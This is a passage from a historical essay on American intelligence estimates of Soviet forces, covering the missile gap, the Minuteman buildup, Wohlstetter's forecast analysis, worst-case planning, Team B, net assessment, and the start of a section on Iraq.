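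Three weeks later, the agencies' June estimate cut the figure for mid-1961 from the CIA's earlier 150 to between 50 and 100, still at least twelve times the real number. The State Department estimated 75 to 125 and the Air Force at least 120. Only the Army and Navy, which estimated "a few", were right.

The lag was partly due to timing. The CIA had already settled on 50 to 100 by 8 May, eight days before the date of the Penkovsky report, and better satellite photographs began to arrive only in June. A footnote in the June estimate mentions a clandestine source's report that talk of hundreds of missiles was "idle talk" among senior Soviet officers. This report very probably came from Penkovsky. Analysts had reason to be careful with it, since he was a new agent repeating what others had told him.

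The method also raised the estimate. The agencies thought the evidence supported two to four operational missile sites, and the Army and Navy disputed even those, but the agreed estimate assumed 10 to 15 to allow for sites that American intelligence had probably missed. As a result, nobody had direct evidence for most of the launchers in the June estimate. The agencies also considered that the Soviets might have developed the missile until mid-1960 and only then begun building bases, so that almost none would exist in early 1961. The Army and Navy accepted this explanation, while the majority thought it was one of three possibilities.

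Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief, objected that the estimate should also have included the largest force that the evidence did not rule out. He put this at 200 launchers, though he admitted that a force half that size was much more likely. He argued that policymakers needed the largest possible figure as much as the probable one. This would have given them the information that worst-case planning requires, but Hilsman wanted to keep the two figures separate.

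Satellite photographs from June and July showed two ICBM complexes. A reconvened Hyland panel concluded in early September that the Soviets had no more than 25 working launch pads. The agencies' revised estimate of 21 September, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961), put the force at 10 to 25 launchers, though the Air Force still estimated about 50. The agencies now believed that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to field only a few of the cumbersome SS-6s and wait for the next generation.

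The agencies made this cut with good coverage of only a little more than half of the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be, so they could not rule out other bases. But many of the places they had suspected were empty, and they now knew what to look for, because Soviet missile bases closely resembled the installations at the test ranges. Of the five complexes they listed as confirmed or possible, two were in places that nobody had suspected. The Air Force was thus right that bases were missing from the list, though it badly overestimated how many.

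### Secrecy, bluff, budgets and an election

The Soviet authorities moved missile equipment at night, kept foreigners out of most of the country, refused to name Tyuratam even after Western newspapers had, and used false addresses in telegrams to hide where missile troops were stationed. Without this secrecy, the mistake could hardly have lasted four years. But secrecy does not explain why most analysts guessed high, because the Army and Navy worked under the same conditions and came close to the truth. In September 1961 the agencies also estimated that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. Satellite photographs had confirmed large-scale deployment within that range, and the total was essentially the same as in June. The agencies had better evidence about these missiles, from several sources, and had not dramatically overestimated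 their number.

Khrushchev's bluff probably did more to prolong the error than to create it. His government had been exaggerating its missile progress since January 1957, but the forecast of 500 missiles followed a real missile test and a real satellite. After he claimed mass production in 1959, the agencies postponed their date for 500 missiles, but they still gave his statements weight. In late 1960 he privately told officials of allied communist countries that 300 missiles would be enough to "destroy" the United States, and in their June 1961 estimate the agencies treated this as a clue to how many he might want.

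The services had the same budget interests as in the bomber dispute, and Bird and Bird attributed much of the exaggeration to the Air Force. The Army's and Navy's interest in a low figure made their correct forecasts easy to dismiss. The Navy's intelligence office had a further problem, according to Kaplan, because its chief had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had built an atomic bomb. Rivalry between the services can explain why the Air Force was at the opposite end of the range from the Army and Navy, but not why the CIA, which did not buy missiles, predicted 150 launchers, or why the State Department usually predicted even more. Those agencies shared the assumption that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as practicable.

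Election politics shaped what the public believed more than what the agencies wrote. With the 1960 election approaching, Symington had a strong motive to accuse Eisenhower of neglect. He and other Democratic senators, including John F. Kennedy, relied largely on the Air Force's figures. They did not know about the U-2 flights, so when Eisenhower said there was no gap, they could not see his evidence. Eisenhower had also asked an aide to find out what had become of the earlier bomber gap, and the answer made him more skeptical of the missile gap.

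American secrecy also misled experts. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending its annual estimates to contractors such as RAND, whose analysts were warning that American bombers might not survive a surprise attack. RAND then received only the Air Force's figures, or the Strategic Air Command's higher ones. Its analysts thought they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against an attack by 150 or 250 Soviet missiles, because they did not know that some agencies expected only 50.

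The agencies' forecasts were falling while the gap became a campaign issue, so politics did not simply drive them up. Parkinson and Potter say the hostile Senate hearing of January 1960 influenced the next several estimates, but they do not say in which direction. In the spring of 1963 Kennedy, by then president and already building up the Minuteman missile force, asked his national security adviser for a history of how the missile gap had come about.

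## What the United States built in response, and the underestimates of the 1960s

If inflated estimates cause racing, American production should have risen with the forecasts of Soviet bombers and missiles and slowed when the forecasts fell. Bomber production partly fits this pattern, but missile production fits it badly, because the United States decided the size of its largest missile force after its intelligence agencies had stopped believing in a missile gap.

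### Bombers and the first missiles

In the late spring of 1955, weeks after observers in Moscow saw ten Bisons flying together, Air Force Secretary Harold Talbott announced that Boeing would build B-52s 35 percent faster. Time reported that the Air Force would have 500 B-52s by 1958 instead of 1959, so the change sped up the existing program without enlarging it. By June 1956 the administration had raised the planned rate again, to a peak of 20 a month in early 1958, according to The Press (1956), a New Zealand newspaper. The Soviet Bison factory never built more than about four bombers a month.

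Eisenhower's government resisted much of the pressure. In January 1956, Aviation Week complained that Defense Secretary Charles Wilson had "junked" the re-equipment of the bomber force by stretching out production, according to Papers Past's *U.S. Air Power Criticised*. When Senate Democrats wanted to add $1.16 billion to the Air Force budget that June, Wilson called the effort "phony" and said the Bison was vastly inferior to the B-52, according to Papers Past's *Extra Money Held Unnecessary*. He later slowed B-52 production and cut the planned output of KC-135 tankers from 20 a month to 15, although the Air Force was short of tankers. Time's *defense airplane slowdown* reports that he slowed the B-52s because a better version was in testing and he did not want to fill the force with old ones, by his own account.

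The United States also built defenses against the bombers. It had more than 8,000 air defense vehicles in 1959 and less than a seventh as many by 1972, according to a 1976 essay by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009). The high bomber forecasts probably contributed to that peak, though Soviet medium bombers on one-way flights were a real threat too.

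By Bird and Bird's count, the government started or accelerated about a dozen strategic attack programs at once after Sputnik. A year later, Wohlstetter (1958) wrote in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that the shock had led to only a slight increase in bomber and missile schedules and a small rise in spending. Wohlstetter thought American forces were dangerously vulnerable and had reason to play down what the government was doing. But new programs cost little at first, and Eisenhower was holding down total spending. *Ike Maps $800 Million Boost* describes one of his budgets, which totaled about $40.9 billion and expanded missile work by squeezing other military spending.

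Wohlstetter's later figures for strategic forces support this. In 1976 dollars, the United States spent between $24 billion and $28 billion a year on these forces from fiscal year 1956 through 1962, less than the peak of $32.6 billion in 1952, during the Korean War. Congress was already considering the fiscal 1956 budget when the ten Bisons appeared. The two gaps did not start the buildup, though they may have kept spending high for longer.

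### A thousand Minutemen

Robert McNamara became Kennedy's Secretary of Defense in January 1961 and made the missile gap his first priority. In the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, he recalled that he and his deputy needed only three or four weeks to find that the United States was ahead. He remembered the balance as roughly 6,000 American warheads to 300 Soviet ones.

Kennedy's first defense plan tripled the rate of Polaris missile submarine construction and doubled the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. The administration kept to the plan after the intelligence agencies gave up the idea of a missile gap in September 1961. In March 1963 the agencies saw no evidence that the Soviets were trying even to match the American number of intercontinental weapons (U.S. Department of State, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63*, 1963). Garthoff records that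 the Soviet force then leveled off at 209 ICBM launchers until 1965. McNamara still settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and he kept that figure in *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, a memorandum on forces for fiscal years 1967 to 1971.

McNamara said the missiles were a hedge. The Soviet Union had few ICBMs but could build many, and nobody in Washington knew whether it would.

Others put more weight on politics. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap. In 1960 the Air Force, whose figures he had used, was planning for thousands of missiles, according to PopMatters' *The Missile Next Door*. *Politics and Force Levels*, Desmond Ball's history of the buildup from the University of California Press, focuses on how Kennedy and McNamara worked together on it. In the political explanation, 1,000 was a number the Air Force and Congress would tolerate, although some White House advisers thought fewer would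 be enough.

The Minuteman also replaced older weapons. In mid-1956 the United States had nearly 1,500 B-47 medium bombers, including reconnaissance versions, and it later retired them all, along with its early Atlas and Titan I missiles. A missile in a hardened silo was more likely to survive a surprise attack than a bomber on an open airfield, so some Minutemen would have made sense even if American officials had known exactly what the Soviets planned. The hedge and the politics better explain why McNamara wanted so many.

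### McNamara's speech of September 1967

McNamara's *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, given in San Francisco on 18 September 1967, contains the best-known official defense of worst-case planning. McNamara said the United States had to be able to absorb a surprise nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker as a functioning society. To size this force, planners had to be conservative about both the enemy's capabilities and its intentions, and assume "a worst plausible case". He believed the Soviets were not seeking the ability to disarm the United States in a first strike, but he called the question "in a sense" irrelevant because the United States would keep enough weapons to retaliate whatever they intended.

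By McNamara's own figures, American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and 400 of them delivered on the Soviet Union would destroy over a third of its population and half its industry. He conceded that the United States had bought more than it needed. It had been unsure of Soviet plans, so it had prepared for a large Soviet buildup that had not yet happened.

He also warned of an "action-reaction phenomenon", in which each side builds in response to the other. For example, he said that if the United States deployed a heavy missile defense across the country, the Soviets would have a strong motive to add enough missiles to cancel it out (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967).

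McNamara's admission is strong evidence that uncertainty can lead a state to build weapons, but it does not show that better satellites would have prevented the buildup. By late 1961 satellites had largely settled how many ICBMs the Soviets had, but McNamara was uncertain about decisions that Soviet leaders might not have made yet. He was also arguing against a heavy missile defense and explaining his own purchases, and uncertainty was an easier reason to give in public than a bargain with the Air Force.

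### Wohlstetter's count

In a 1974 study, which he restated in the 1976 essay, Wohlstetter attacked the idea that the United States habitually overestimated Soviet forces and so drove an arms race. He collected all the long-term forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers he could find in the Defense Secretaries' annual presentations to Congress from 1962 to 1972, 51 in total. He chose these because they were official, specific enough to be proved wrong, and used to justify the budget. He then compared each forecast range with what the Soviets had deployed by mid-1972 or earlier.

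| Part of the forecast range | Compared with actual Soviet deployment |
|---|---|
| Low end | Never above it |
| Midpoint | Above it twice |
| High end | Reached it nine times |

The high end of the ICBM forecasts reached the actual number in only two cases out of 11. The midpoints of the submarine missile forecasts averaged about three-quarters of the real figure. The Secretaries also repeatedly predicted that the Soviets would retire many bombers, especially medium bombers, but the Soviets kept more than predicted.

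The ICBM forecasts also got worse. The Secretaries predicted about a third of the ICBM silos that the Soviets went on to start and finish, and that share fell by roughly eight percentage points a year. One critic, Michael Nacht, thought the forecasts had improved, because the ratio of predicted to actual launchers rose over the years. Comparing predicted additions with actual additions is fairer, because the totals include missiles the forecaster already knows about. Wohlstetter replied to Nacht with an invented forecaster who predicts every year that a rival will add 10 missiles, while the rival adds 100. The forecast total is 10 against an actual 100 in the first year, and 910 against 1,000 in the tenth, when 900 of the missiles were already in place.

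Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone, who favored arms control, objected that no serious analyst thought the United States invariably overestimated. Wohlstetter answered by quoting Stone's own statement that the Defense Department "invariably exaggerates the Soviet threat". Paul Warnke, another advocate of arms control, argued that two countries could be racing even if they increased their spending at different rates. Wohlstetter pointed out that American strategic spending had fallen by about 8 percent a year in constant dollars from 1961 to 1976.

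This account of the critics comes from Wohlstetter, who fiercely opposed them. The 51 forecasts he counted also overlap. Several covered the same years and the same buildup, so a single mistaken belief about Soviet plans could have made most of them wrong. The count is therefore better evidence of one long error than of 51 separate ones. It still refutes the claim that American agencies always guessed high, and the charge of underestimation later helped bring about Team B, a 1976 review by outside critics of American estimates of the Soviet Union.

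The CIA's own history, *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, also found that the agencies underestimated Soviet ICBM launchers in the 1960s, by about as many as they had overestimated them in the previous decade. Because the Soviet force was by then much larger, the error was a far smaller percentage of it.

### Why the forecasts ran low

Satellites helped the agencies most with silos already under construction, which took about a year and a half to finish. When analysts forecast how many of the ICBM launchers already begun would be ready by a given date, the midpoint of their range was only 3 percent too low, and for submarine missiles it was 2 percent too high. Their forecasts went wrong on silos where construction had not yet started.

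To estimate how many missiles the Soviets would build, analysts had to guess what Soviet leaders wanted. Many Americans in the mid-1960s thought a couple of hundred missiles aimed at cities would satisfy those leaders, because such a force could deter an attack. In April 1965 McNamara told U.S. News & World Report that there was no indication the Soviets sought a nuclear force as large as the American one. The CIA history says analysts failed to recognize how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile numbers.

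Khrushchev had held total military spending fairly steady by cutting conventional forces while he built missiles. The leaders who overthrew him in 1964 expanded both, which forecasters in 1962 could hardly have foreseen. Later forecasts were worse, even though analysts could by then see the buildup. *Russia Rushes ICBMs, U.S. Studies Own Pace* reports that McNamara, who had been saying that an American lead of three or four to one would last, now promised only a "substantial" advantage.

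Embarrassment over the missile gap probably contributed to the underestimates. In January 1964 McNamara reminded Congress of three forecasts from the gap years that had been far too high and warned it to keep them in mind when considering the new figures. The midpoint of his new forecast for 1967 was 120 silos too low, and the forecast he gave the following year was further off. Wohlstetter thought overcorrection could not explain why the error lasted so long. He noticed that the annual defense reports of 1962 and 1963 had not mentioned the missile gap, and that McNamara brought it up again when he wanted to resist the services' requests for money.

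McNamara thus had a budgetary reason to prefer a low forecast, as the Air Force had had to prefer a high one in the 1950s. But the Air Force's own forecasts suggest that budgets did not decide the matter, because it stopped guessing high. At first its forecasts exceeded both the agreed figure and the real one. From the autumn of 1963, however, even its highest figures for the more distant years were too low. It accepted the agreed forecast in 1967, just after the count of Soviet silos had risen by 380 in a year, when a high forecast would have been easiest to defend.

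The most convincing explanation for the errors of both decades is that analysts relied on mistaken beliefs about Soviet priorities where they had no evidence. In the 1950s they thought the Soviets would hurry to build a large force that could strike the United States. According to Wohlstetter, they overestimated Soviet ICBMs and underestimated the shorter-range missiles the Soviets would have by 1963 by about the same number. In the 1960s they thought Soviet leaders would stop at a modest deterrent. Poor visibility left more room for such beliefs, but it did not determine whether the agencies guessed high or low.

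### How far the Soviets reacted

The Soviet Union had 209 ICBM launchers in 1965 and 1,527 in October 1972, according to a 1972 estimate published by The Black Vault. The timing fits a delayed reaction to Kennedy's buildup, since new missiles take years to develop and deploy. History News Network cites an oral-history roundtable in Stockholm as evidence that Soviet leaders sought parity or better because they felt strategically inferior. If so, the Soviet buildup was partly a response to the Minuteman missiles McNamara had bought as a hedge against it.

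However, the Soviets kept adding launchers after the United States had stopped at 1,000 Minutemen. Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, quote Secretary of Defense Harold Brown, who said in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". They also cite a 1995 study for the Pentagon, which found that the Soviets responded to American advances in technology, but that the number of Soviet weapons grew mainly because the Soviet arms industry needed steady production. The paper sets out to rebut the charge that American weapons programs drive arms races, and much of its evidence comes from former American officials. But it does not deny that the two sides influenced each other, and it quotes a 1981 Pentagon history that found "complex patterns of mutual influence". Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*,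 agreed with Wohlstetter that the phrase "arms race" could mislead, but observed that each country watched the other's programs almost desperately.

American building probably strengthened the Soviet wish to catch up, but Soviet industry and politics had more to do with how far the buildup went. In response to the Soviet surge, McNamara did not order more Minutemen, but he sped up Poseidon, a new submarine missile, as a hedge in case the Soviets deployed a full missile defense and put several warheads on each of their large ICBMs. American officials feared that the Tallinn system, a Soviet network of defensive missiles, could stop ballistic missiles, but they later judged it to be weak, according to the U.S. Department of State. Planners were still preparing for the worst about Soviet defenses while American estimates of Soviet launchers were too low. From about 1960 to 1972, the number of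 American offensive warheads grew by roughly half, though the average warhead became much less powerful.

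## Worst-case planning, Team B and net assessment, 1966 to today

The American planners who hedged against Soviet missile defenses were practicing capabilities-based planning, which many officers still defend. It means preparing for what a rival could do, regardless of what it seems to intend. Supporters point out that a change of mind or a coup can alter a government's intentions overnight, while a missile force takes years to build, so a state that waits for proof of hostile intent may start too late. They add that losing a war for lack of weapons is worse than wasting money on weapons that are never needed. McNamara relied on this reasoning in his 1967 speech to set aside the question of what Soviet leaders wanted.

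Worst-case planning goes further than capabilities-based planning, which requires evidence that the rival could build a certain force. A worst-case planner prepares for any force that the evidence doesn't rule out. The two methods give similar answers when a state has good evidence about its rival, but as the evidence gets thinner, the state can rule out less and the worst case grows.

### How likely a threat has to be

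Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the costs of the two mistakes. Suppose a needless build-up costs 1 and being unprepared for a real threat costs 9. Call the probability that the threat is real p. Building then has an expected cost of 1 − p, because the money is wasted only if there is no threat. Not building has an expected cost of 9p. Building is cheaper when 1 − p is less than 9p, which means when the threat is more than 10 percent likely. (This assumes that preparing works, and it ignores the cost of weapons that turn out to be needed.)

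If the rival reacts to a needless build-up by arming too, and this adds 3 to the cost of the build-up, the expected cost of building becomes 4(1 − p). Building is then the better choice only when p is above 4/13, or about 31 percent. A planner who ignores the rival's reaction will build by mistake when the threat is between 10 and 31 percent likely.

The same numbers illustrate the effect of losing sight of a rival. Suppose a state faces a possible threat in 100 cases, and the threat is real in 15 of them. With perfect visibility, the state builds only in those 15 cases. With no visibility, it has to treat every case as a 15 percent risk. If its threshold for building is 10 percent, it builds in all 100 cases, even though nobody has exaggerated the threat. If its threshold is 31 percent, it builds in none and is unprepared in the 15 cases where the threat is real. Poor visibility can therefore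 lead to more building or less, depending on whether the risk exceeds the threshold.

The thresholds also depend heavily on the harm from being unprepared, which nobody can measure. If that harm is 99 instead of 9, they fall to 1 percent and about 4 percent. People who think defeat would nearly destroy their country will favor building on almost any evidence, and some now argue this way about Chinese AI.

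### Objections to planning for the worst

One objection is that planners cannot leave intentions out. For example, the analysts who forecast 800 Soviet heavy bombers were already guessing at Soviet priorities when they chose to focus on heavy bombers. Soviet industry could instead have made many more medium bombers, tanks or tractors. Analysts need such guesses less when they have good evidence of what a rival is building.

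Several worst-case assumptions taken together may describe no real opponent. Suppose a planner assumes that the rival's missiles are unusually numerous, accurate and reliable, and that its anti-submarine forces and missile defenses are unusually good. If each assumption has a one in ten chance of being true and they are independent, all five will be true once in 100,000 times. The assumptions are seldom fully independent. A determined government might do well at several, though it would have to pay for all five from one budget.

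The rival may be planning the same way, and the two can then fall into the cycle of action and reaction that McNamara described, although neither wants a war. Supporters of capabilities-based planning can rightly reply that a state cannot safely disarm in the hope that its rival will follow. But that is a reason to estimate how the rival will react, which planners who look only at capabilities tend not to do.

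### The outside teams of 1976

In August 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, urged President Gerald Ford to let outsiders challenge the estimates of Soviet strategic weapons. Its members thought the intelligence agencies were underestimating Soviet progress. The Director of Central Intelligence, William Colby, put the idea off, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to it in 1976, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). Two of the three outside teams examined technical questions, Soviet air defenses and missile accuracy. The third, which is usually what people mean by Team B, examined Soviet objectives.

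Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led Team B. The other members were Professor William Van Cleave, Thomas Wolfe of RAND, and two retired generals, Daniel Graham and John Vogt. Its five advisers included Paul Nitze, a former senior defense official, and Paul Wolfowitz, then at the government's arms control agency. CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* acknowledges that the organizers deliberately chose people who took a darker view of the Soviet Union than the agencies did. The team had twelve weeks and the same secret information as the agencies. Sherman Kent was one of the experts who briefed it.

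The two sides disagreed sharply about the same evidence, so differences in what they could see cannot explain the disagreement. However, because the organizers picked known critics, the exercise does not show what a neutral group would have concluded.

Team B's report, available as CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), traced the agencies' errors to the way they collected intelligence. The Soviet Union was so closed that human contacts, once the main source of foreign intelligence, played only a small part. The agencies relied mainly on satellites and listening devices, which provided good evidence about weapons but very little about aims. Yet nobody can interpret a count of missiles without some idea of what they are for. According to Team B, analysts who avoided the question of Soviet aims had unknowingly assumed that Soviet leaders thought like Americans.

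In the 1950s, analysts overestimated how many bombers the Soviets would build because they assumed that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. Team B thought the same kind of mistake was now making them underestimate Soviet plans. In its view, analysts assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack because Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide. They also assumed that Soviet leaders shared the American preference for spending on civilian goods over weapons. Team B cited a 1964 estimate in which analysts saw no reason to believe the Soviets wished to match the American number of ICBMs, a number the Soviets later passed.

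Team B had good grounds for criticizing past estimates. Wohlstetter had already shown that official forecasts of Soviet missiles were too low. *The US Intelligence Community's Assessments of Soviet Intentions*, a study of the later 1970s, also finds that most estimates dealt with Soviet forces and military plans, and that analysts made little effort to understand political aims.

Team B filled the gap with Soviet military doctrine, leaders' speeches and Russian history. It concluded that Soviet leaders sought superiority in every kind of weapon, believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, and might pose their greatest short-term threat between about 1980 and 1983. It also accused the agencies of judging each Soviet program separately, dismissing each as indecisive, and so missing their combined effect. This is a fair answer to the objection about multiplied worst cases, because programs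 that serve a single plan are not independent, but Team B first had to show that such a plan existed.

### How the forecasts turned out

The Backfire was a new Soviet bomber, and the agencies disagreed about whether it could attack the United States. Most of them thought it could fly about 2,800 nautical miles and return without refueling. An analysis of twelve flights suggested it could fly only 1,850 to 2,100 and return. Team B considered the dispute academic, because every Backfire Americans had seen was equipped to refuel in the air. It admitted that the Soviets had few tanker aircraft, had practiced refueling very little and mostly flew the Backfire on short missions. It still thought the bomber could well be meant for targets in both Europe and America.

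Team B expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfires by early 1984, but it had about 235 that year. Just over 20 were in service when Team B wrote, so reaching 500 would have required more than 60 a year. In 1979 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, assured President Jimmy Carter that production would not exceed 30 a year. Team B's forecast was too high by a factor of about two, compared with about five in the bomber gap.

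Team B's worst reasoning was about submarines. The intelligence agencies had repeatedly estimated that the Soviets would be unable to find American missile submarines in the open ocean on a useful scale, and in 1975 they saw little potential for this in the next ten years. Team B knew that the Soviets were spending heavily on ways to detect submarines without sound, for example by their magnetic fields or wakes. It found the absence of any finished system "difficult to understand" and suggested that some systems might already be in use without having been noticed. The Soviet navy put wake detectors on some of its own submarines, but it is not known to have ever been able to track American missile submarines across the ocean. Team B also made the more modest and reasonable point that the chance of Soviet success was greater than zero.

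It also expected the Soviets to continue with the SS-16, an intercontinental missile that trucks could carry. It feared that they could quickly convert the shorter-range SS-20 into an SS-16 by adding a third stage. The Soviets never fielded the SS-16 in large numbers, and in the SALT II treaty of 1979 they agreed not to produce, test or deploy it. They later destroyed their SS-20s under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

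Team B did better on Soviet military spending, which the agencies had underestimated, though they were already correcting that error. An informant who had seen the Soviet military budget for 1970 reported that it was twice the American estimate. Team B took this as proof that weapons had almost the highest priority in a large and growing economy, and that civilian needs would not limit them in the foreseeable future. The economy then slowed badly. In 1983 the CIA reported that Soviet weapons purchases had hardly grown since 1976, the year Team B finished its work.

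According to the encyclopedia article *Team B*, Garthoff later judged that virtually all of Team B's criticisms had proved wrong. That judgment seems too harsh on Team B's account of the 1960s, but it is close to right about the forecasts. The 1995 Pentagon study of Soviet decisions, based partly on interviews with former Soviet officials, also counts against Team B's view of Soviet aims. It concluded that Americans had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how much the fear of nuclear war restrained Soviet leaders.

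In *Team B*, the political scientist Robert Farley (2004) argues that the team's members decided what the Soviet Union wanted and then inferred what capabilities it must have. If so, they did the opposite of capabilities-based planning. They were right that analysts have to judge a rival's aims, but they were much too sure of their own judgment, and when they found no weapon, they treated the Soviet aim as evidence that one existed.

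Team B's defenders think it improved American intelligence all the same. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (2025) credits it with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat, and argues that analysts still assume too readily that adversaries think like Americans. Pipes defended the exercise in *Team B, The Reality Behind the Myth* (1986). A cover note on the CIA's copy recommends the article to all the national intelligence officers, the officials responsible for the estimates, so at least one senior colleague thought they could learn from it. Defenders can also point to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, which fits Team B's warning that Soviet leaders would take more risks as they grew stronger.

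The Senate committee did not try to decide who was right about the Soviet Union. It approved of outside reviews and found the two technical teams constructive, but thought the choice of members had predetermined what the team on objectives would conclude. It also criticized the agencies for sending fairly junior specialists to debate well-known authorities. Senator Gary Hart went further and called the exercise a cover for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. He saw "real value" in worst-case analysis but did not want it to dominate the estimate. He wanted the director to list what a rival might do and separately give a best judgment of what it would do, much as Hilsman had proposed in 1961.

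Farley holds Team B partly responsible for the American military build-up that began under Carter and grew under Ronald Reagan. Team B's conclusions leaked to the press in late 1976 and gave supporters of higher spending a useful argument. But the committee rejected a newspaper claim that Team B had turned that year's estimate around "180 degrees". The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan also gave Carter and Congress a more obvious reason to spend. Team B probably contributed to the build-up but was not necessary for it.

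### Andrew Marshall and net assessment

Andrew Marshall, a RAND economist who later worked at the Pentagon and briefed Team B, had been working on a different approach, called net assessment, since the 1960s. It compares both sides' strengths, weaknesses, habits and trends instead of only counting the rival's forces. Team B said it had not attempted a net assessment, since it hardly considered American forces and did not ask whether the Soviets could achieve what they wanted.

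In *Problems of Estimating Military Power* (1966), Marshall argued that lists of troops and weapons are a poor measure of power. What a force can do depends on its enemy, its allies, its supplies and where it fights. He also doubted that analysts could predict a rival's future forces by working out what a sensible government would buy. Armed services and arms factories have their own routines and compete for money, so what they built last year often predicts what they will build next year better than any theory about their leaders' goals.

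In *Long-Term Competition with the Soviets* (1972), Marshall treated the rivalry as a decades-long contest between two sides with limited budgets. He argued that the United States should look for lasting asymmetries, such as things it could do cheaply that the Soviets could counter only at great expense. The following year the Pentagon set up the Office of Net Assessment, which Marshall directed until January 2015. Its task was to give the Secretary of Defense independent assessments of the competition with the Soviet Union, including each side's advantages and the likely sources of trouble and opportunity, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute (CNAS, 2025).

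American bombers illustrate the method. By the mid-1970s they could look like a waste of money, because missiles reached their targets much faster and Soviet air defenses were the largest in the world, with roughly 2,500 interceptor aircraft and 10,000 missile launchers. An analyst counting forces would see these defenses simply as a Soviet strength, but one doing a net assessment would also ask why the Soviets had built so many and what they had given up to do it.

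Marshall and others argued for a new bomber, the B-1, on the grounds that the Soviet Union would probably keep paying for air defense as long as the United States kept bombers that might get through. The Soviet Union had the world's longest frontier to guard, and its leaders remembered the German surprise attack of 1941. Air defense was also a separate branch of the Soviet armed forces, whose commanders had strong reasons to ask for more money. The United States had dismantled most of its own air defenses and did not have to match this spending. Soviet interceptors posed no threat to American cities, while the same money could have bought missiles that did.

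This reasoning can lower the threshold for building. The higher threshold of 31 percent assumed that the rival's reaction would do harm. If the rival instead builds defenses that threaten nobody, its reaction may do almost no harm, and a state may even want to provoke it. Net assessment can therefore justify more building as easily as less. One weakness in the argument for the B-1 is that the Soviets might have spent nearly as much on air defense anyway. They had several other possible enemies, and their arms industry tended to keep producing whatever it already made.

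The doubled estimate of Soviet military spending shows how net assessment differed from Team B's approach. The agencies had thought the Soviets spent 6 to 8 percent of their national output on defense. The new estimate raised that to 12 to 16 percent, or 16 to 21 percent if the economy was also a quarter smaller than Americans believed. Marshall thought, correctly, that the CIA was overrating the Soviet economy. Team B took the higher spending as a sign of determination, while Marshall saw it as a burden that a weak economy could not carry indefinitely.

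### Limits of the method

Planners can seldom use a net assessment to decide how many missiles to buy. The assessment depends heavily on its writer's judgment, and outsiders could rarely check the work of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment because most of it was secret. Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025) describes the office as "often secretive and sometimes opaque". An idea about the next twenty years may also be too vague to disprove.

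Poor visibility is a problem for this method too. Analysts can count silos by satellite, but to learn how a rival's organizations behave they need its internal writings, people who have left it, or contact of the kind the Los Alamos scientists had with their Chinese counterparts. This knowledge tends to stay true for longer than a weapons count, which may be out of date in a year, because a military service can keep the same habits for decades. A state that has studied its rival closely is therefore better prepared to lose contact with it.

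The Senate committee recommended in 1978 that the National Security Council commission net assessments, because the intelligence estimates were not designed to compare the two sides. The Pentagon's net assessment office continued after the Soviet Union collapsed and turned to other rivals, including China.

### The office since March 2025

On 13 March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of Net Assessment closed. The order moved all the office's employees to other jobs and canceled its contracts (Breaking Defense, *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*, 2025). The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the same day that the department would rebuild the office to match its strategic priorities (Bertuca, *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*, 2025).

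Analysts at Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS, 2025) thought politics was at least part of the reason. They cited a Pentagon social media post from the next day that accused the office of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax".

The office seems to have come back in a smaller form. In October 2025 The Washington Post reported that Hegseth had restored and downgraded it, and the encyclopedia article *Office of Net Assessment* adds that it has a reduced budget. But an August 2026 list of senior positions from the Pentagon's historical office, Department of Defense (2026), still describes both the office and the post of director as disestablished. The last director it lists is James Baker, who left on the day the office closed. The list may be out of date. A small office may also exist again without a director who reports directly to the secretary, which would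 fit the Post's description of a downgrade.

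## Iraq before and after the inspectors left, 1991 to 2005

Outsiders had some access to Iraq's weapons programs and then lost it, which never happened with Soviet bombers and missiles. United Nations inspectors worked in Iraq from 1991 until December 1998, stayed away for almost four years, and returned in November 2002. American agencies estimated Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons throughout, and after the invasion of March 2003 the United States could check those estimates on the ground. Because the United States responded by invading, the Iraq case can show whether losing sight of a program raises estimates of it, but not whether higher estimates lead to racing.

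### The surprise of 1991

In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, American analysts judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. They had not detected a coordinated program. After Iraq's defeat in early 1991, inspectors and defectors revealed a large one, in which Iraqi scientists had been trying several methods of enriching uranium at once. This account comes from *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a 2005 report by the WMD (weapons of mass destruction) Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb. Kenneth Pollack, who was a CIA analyst in 1990 and later argued for invading Iraq, writes in *Spies, Lies, and Weapons* (2004) that the agencies had estimated Iraq was at least five years from a bomb when it was six to 24 months away.

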